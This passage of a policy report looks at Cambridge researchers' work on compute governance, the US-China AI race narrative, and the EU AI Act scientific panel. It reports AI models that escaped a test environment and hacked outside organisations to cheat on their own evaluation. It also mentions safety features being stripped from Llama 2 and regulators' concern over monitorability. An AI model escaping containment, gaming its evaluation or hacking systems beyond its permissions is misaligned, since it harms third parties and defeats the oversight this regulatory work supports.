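| Remote enforcement | A regulator renews a digital licence on each chip, which slows or stops without it | Hackers or a rogue AI system could shut down important computers |
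| Shared start switch | A training run begins only when several parties approve it | Each party with a veto gains great power |

Sastry and colleagues described these as sketches and disagreed about which would be desirable. The University of Cambridge's launch announcement, *Artificial intelligence*, less cautiously described the report as "calling for regulation" of compute.

Compute controls also carry broader risks. Records of what people compute could expose private lives and trade secrets, and a regulator's files would attract spies. Central control over compute could help governments suppress dissent or help large companies shape the rules in their own favour. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend exempting consumer hardware and small-scale computing. They would use controls only against harms too large to compensate afterwards, review the controls at least once a year, and build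 in privacy technology and legal safeguards such as judicial review.

They give a threshold of 10^26 operations as an example, and say that renting this much computing power would cost at least $100 million. Their own assumptions imply a cost of roughly $520 million. A chip capable of 990 trillion operations a second, running at 30% of capacity, would need about 94 million hours, at $5.60 an hour. The $100 million figure fits a model the size of GPT-4. Either sum is far beyond the means of an individual or a university laboratory, so the measure would apply to few users at first.

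Regulating AI through compute may not stay effective, though, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability every year, and chips keep getting cheaper. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so regulators could at least see new dangers coming and use the time to prepare defences. That works less well for specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute, and a dangerous biological model might need just as little. Changing a model after training takes even less. In 2023 researchers removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200.

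In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered companies to report large computing clusters and to notify the government before the biggest training runs. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Biden's 2022 export controls, meant to keep advanced chips from China, had a more mixed reception. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to make its own chips.

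Companies also disagreed about the controls. Transformer reported that Anthropic's chief executive had called for tighter controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, called them misguided. The controls also had gaps, since Chinese buyers could try to smuggle chips or rent computing power from cloud companies, as Sastry and colleagues had noted in 2024. So far the United States has used its control over chips mostly to hold back a rival. Sastry and colleagues warned that this use could weaken that control, because a country without access to chips has a strong reason to build a separate supply chain.

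### Is China racing?

According to The Wire China, the Biden administration built its export controls partly to secure a lead over China in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, AI:FAR's director, thinks this US-China race is largely imaginary. His 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" starts from the premise that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the paper at length. Ó hÉigeartaigh finds that Western speakers, and hardly anyone in China, promote the strong version of the story, in which the winner gains global dominance. Many of these speakers profit from it through investments or lighter regulation. He argues that the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

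Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals. One of his co-authors provides much of the evidence in the Transformer article, which draws on their joint research. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring paths to general AI. The Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to centralise compute, which a state-led project on the American model would need.

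The article also describes how the story has helped American companies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, claimed that it would let China take the lead. Transformer has its own interest in the subject, since its main funder also supported some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy, as the article discloses.

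People who believe in the race worry about what they could lose. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the Chinese Communist Party to eventually recognise the importance of AGI. If he is right, its present priorities are little reassurance. If the first country to succeed gains a lasting advantage, waiting for proof of China's intentions could mean acting too late. China has also shown some signs of ambition. In 2017 its government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

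Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence cannot rule this out, because published plans and budgets are good evidence of a government's priorities but reveal little about its secret projects or what it will decide in five years. However, his opponents' case mostly concerns what China might do and does not show that China is already racing. *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that no such race is under way, and opposes starting one.

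The practical disagreement is over whether an American sprint would protect the United States or provoke the race it fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that China may not be racing now, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Intelligence Rising can't settle this question because its designers assumed a race when they wrote the rules. However, teams that believed they were about to lose often attacked, which is a reason to worry about provocation.

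### Cooperation and CSER's part in the research

Ó hÉigeartaigh's recent case for international cooperation follows from his criticism of the AI race narrative. If each side believes the other is racing for dominance, neither has much reason to accept limits. The Transformer article gives an example from a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of America's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, had made life harder for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. By spring 2026 the American and Chinese governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI. Alongside his projects with Chinese research leaders, Ó hÉigeartaigh has pursued the argument in "When the chips are down", a paper with Liu, Snell and Hashim.

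Better relations would not remove the temptation to cheat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that a workable agreement must guarantee that both democratic and non-democratic states keep their autonomy, whoever builds the most advanced AI first. Otherwise the losing side may see the winner's success as a threat to its existence. They could not say how to hold the winner to such a promise. The compute report describes a partial solution for the period before anyone has won, in which chips could keep secure logs of their work. Inspectors could then check how much computing a training run had used without seeing a company's secrets. This technology was at an early stage in 2024.

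CSER's published work on AI catastrophe since November 2023 includes the race study and the compute report. Avin was CSER's author on both, working with people at other institutions. CSER's overview of AI:FAR's work highlights papers from before the institute opened, so it is a poor guide to anything newer. Several of those papers anticipated the present argument. Belfield and Christian Ruhl warned policymakers in 2022 to be wary of claims about new arms races, and the compute report cites them on the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet strength created pressure for more American missiles. Matthijs Maas studied the history of technological restraint and its lessons for AI.

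## Advising governments and the European Union

In November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 governments agreed that the risks of the most advanced general-purpose AI needed attention. In *The AI Summit was a promising start*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) called the agreement "much-needed progress" but only a first step.

He already had evidence that companies would not do enough by themselves. Shortly before the summit, the government had published 42 recommended practices for frontier AI companies, and he helped review how well the six biggest companies met them. According to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, CFI led the review, which involved 15 academics. No company met every standard, and Meta and Amazon received lower grades than the others. None had prepared responses to worst-case scenarios or allowed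 outside scrutiny of its training data.

In the article, which the University of Cambridge published on 8 November, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that voluntary self-regulation was not enough. He argued that regulators needed expertise and the power to intervene at every stage of a model's development, as they do with new medicines. He wanted the next two summits, in South Korea and France, to work towards international regulation and settle which standards countries could set for themselves. This work, he said, had to include China and the poorer countries that were mostly absent from Bletchley. He also warned against letting extreme risks distract from existing harms such as bias and election misinformation.

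The article came out after the summit, so it could not have influenced the outcome. But Ó hÉigeartaigh now chairs a panel that advises a regulator with some of the powers he asked for.

### The Scientific Panel and its powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has set up a scientific panel of independent experts under Article 68 of the EU's AI Act. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, and supports the national authorities that supervise AI products. The Commission lists the panel's main duties as warning of systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate models, and helping with this supervision.

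*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the panel. It can have up to 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed. Every EU country should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, and at least four-fifths of members must come from the EU or from Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

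The panel must go through the AI Office and the Commission to demand information from a company. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, first needs the support of a third of the panel, which is 20 people when all 60 seats are filled. The rapporteur must then show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is justified, and must give reasons if it refuses. If the office agrees, the Commission can send the request to the company. Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task see the answers.

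The panel needs a majority, 31 of its 60 members, to send an alert to the AI Office, but no outside approval. The Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, allows an alert when the panel suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground could cover a powerful model whose provider has not accepted the extra duties for such models.

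Suppose panel members suspect that a newly released model can break into hospital computers without human help. If 31 of them vote for an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to respond once it has all the information it needs. It could demand the company's test results or have the model evaluated, possibly by a panel member. It could also ask the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing any of this, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. If it finds the evidence too weak, it closes the alert, and the regulation gives the panel no way to overrule that decision.

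### The Cambridge members

The European Commission announced the panel on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Three of the 60 members work at CFI: Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo. Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo specialise in evaluation, one of the main subjects on which the panel advises. All three work in Britain, but the Commission lists them under Ireland, Italy and Spain.

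The members nominated Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the Commission makes the appointment after the panel recommends a candidate. By mid-November Ó hÉigeartaigh was acting as chair at a meeting of the Advisory Forum, a separate body of companies, charities and academics, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission consults the chair when it assigns members to tasks. The chair can request a hearing with outside groups if at least three members want one, but cannot issue an alert alone.

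The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced* notes that panel members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's decisions are therefore not the institute's, and CFI staff hold only one in twenty votes.

The independence rules are particularly relevant to Hernández-Orallo because an OpenAI grant supports his research and the panel has been helping to question the company. The regulation does not mention research grants, but it requires members to declare anything that others could reasonably see as a conflict of interest. The Commission publishes these declarations. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide together, must manage any conflicts.

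### The panel's first months

The panel held its first meeting shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Until then, the office could deal with AI companies only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can now compel them to cooperate, and companies that break the rules face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

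By that time, AI agents had already caused serious incidents. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), they did it to cheat on their own evaluation. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing. The same day, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

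In August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission asked how the companies protected their models, whether they allowed independent testing, and how they monitored models after release. It has not credited the panel with any part in these requests.

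On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The agenda included the loss-of-control incidents and monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. Members also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors.

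Five days later Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked the two companies for more. Uuk's newsletter reports that it also wanted information on claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

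The panel contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed in their risk assessments, safety and security. These subjects closely match those of the November requests, so those requests probably included the panel's questions. The Commission decided to send the requests and has the legal power to enforce them. Its notice does not identify which questions came from the panel or which members proposed them, and it mentions no alert.

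The panel first met in person in Brussels on 23 November. The AI Office reported on its enforcement work and said where it needed scientific advice, and members could propose their own topics. Members then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Can the AI Office act on advice?

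The panel's advice is of little use if the AI Office lacks the authority or staff to act on it. Some lawyers think the office has no authority over the July incidents because they happened during testing, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. That would give the EU much of the stage-by-stage oversight that Ó hÉigeartaigh called for in 2023. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus. The Act is a product law designed for goods placed on the market, and it is unclear how it applies to an unreleased model that damages a real system.

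Critics also complain that enforcement is too slow. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said it was "not on the level" he would like and thought the Commission's working methods unsuited to such a fast-moving technology. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical expertise.

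The staffing figures support this concern, although they are hard to reconcile. In late July, Stan counted 36 people in the enforcement unit. Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On 31 July, McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). In late September, however, the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40, so the new staff may not have arrived or may have gone to other units. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have fewer than a hundred people to oversee companies across three continents.

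An open letter to EU leaders warned that the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories, including Stuart Russell, want the EU to check those claims and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

The Commission replies that it already has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Virkkunen called the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The Commission can also point out that it sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers. This partly answers the complaint about pace, since the law did not let it compel companies any earlier. The complaint about resources remains, because a regulator with ample powers can still have too few experts to use them.

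The uncertainty over testing matters more for the panel. An alert about a model on sale in Europe could quickly lead to a restriction or recall, but an alert about a model that has never left the laboratory could end in a legal dispute. Some of the most serious incidents so far began in the laboratory.

### Evidence of influence on decisions

The Commission's notice of 25 November is the best evidence that the panel has affected what a regulator does. Questions from the panel went into formal requests that two of the leading AI companies must answer. However, the panel has 60 members, and no published evidence connects a particular question to Cambridge research. The AI Office also has other scientific advice, including from its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who is also on the panel.

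Better evidence of influence may come from the panel's opinions and recommendations, which the regulation requires to be public unless they would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. If an opinion relied on CFI's evaluation methods and the AI Office then changed how it tests models, readers could trace the influence of the research on the decision. The paper on proportionate testing that Hernández-Orallo wrote with AI Office staff is a plausible route for such influence, but it does not show that the office has adopted the method.

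Cambridge's other advisory roles are less directly connected to decisions. According to the Institute for Government, governments at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now also sits on the EU panel. That project became the International AI Safety Report, and Cambridge researchers helped to review the 2026 edition. Reviewers comment on a draft that others write and governments can ignore, so this shows only that the researchers were consulted. A Cambridge academic also took a seat on the UN's panel on AI in February 2026, but the appointment doesn't show what their advice achieved.

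In Britain, the review of company safety policies gave the public a way to compare companies at the time of the summit. This was useful, but it does not show that any company or minister acted differently because of it. The compute report came out in 2024, so it cannot have prompted the American reporting rules of October 2023. The most direct testimony of influence is still the British official's tribute to Cave, which concerns work on data ethics, rather than catastrophic risk, from before the institute existed.
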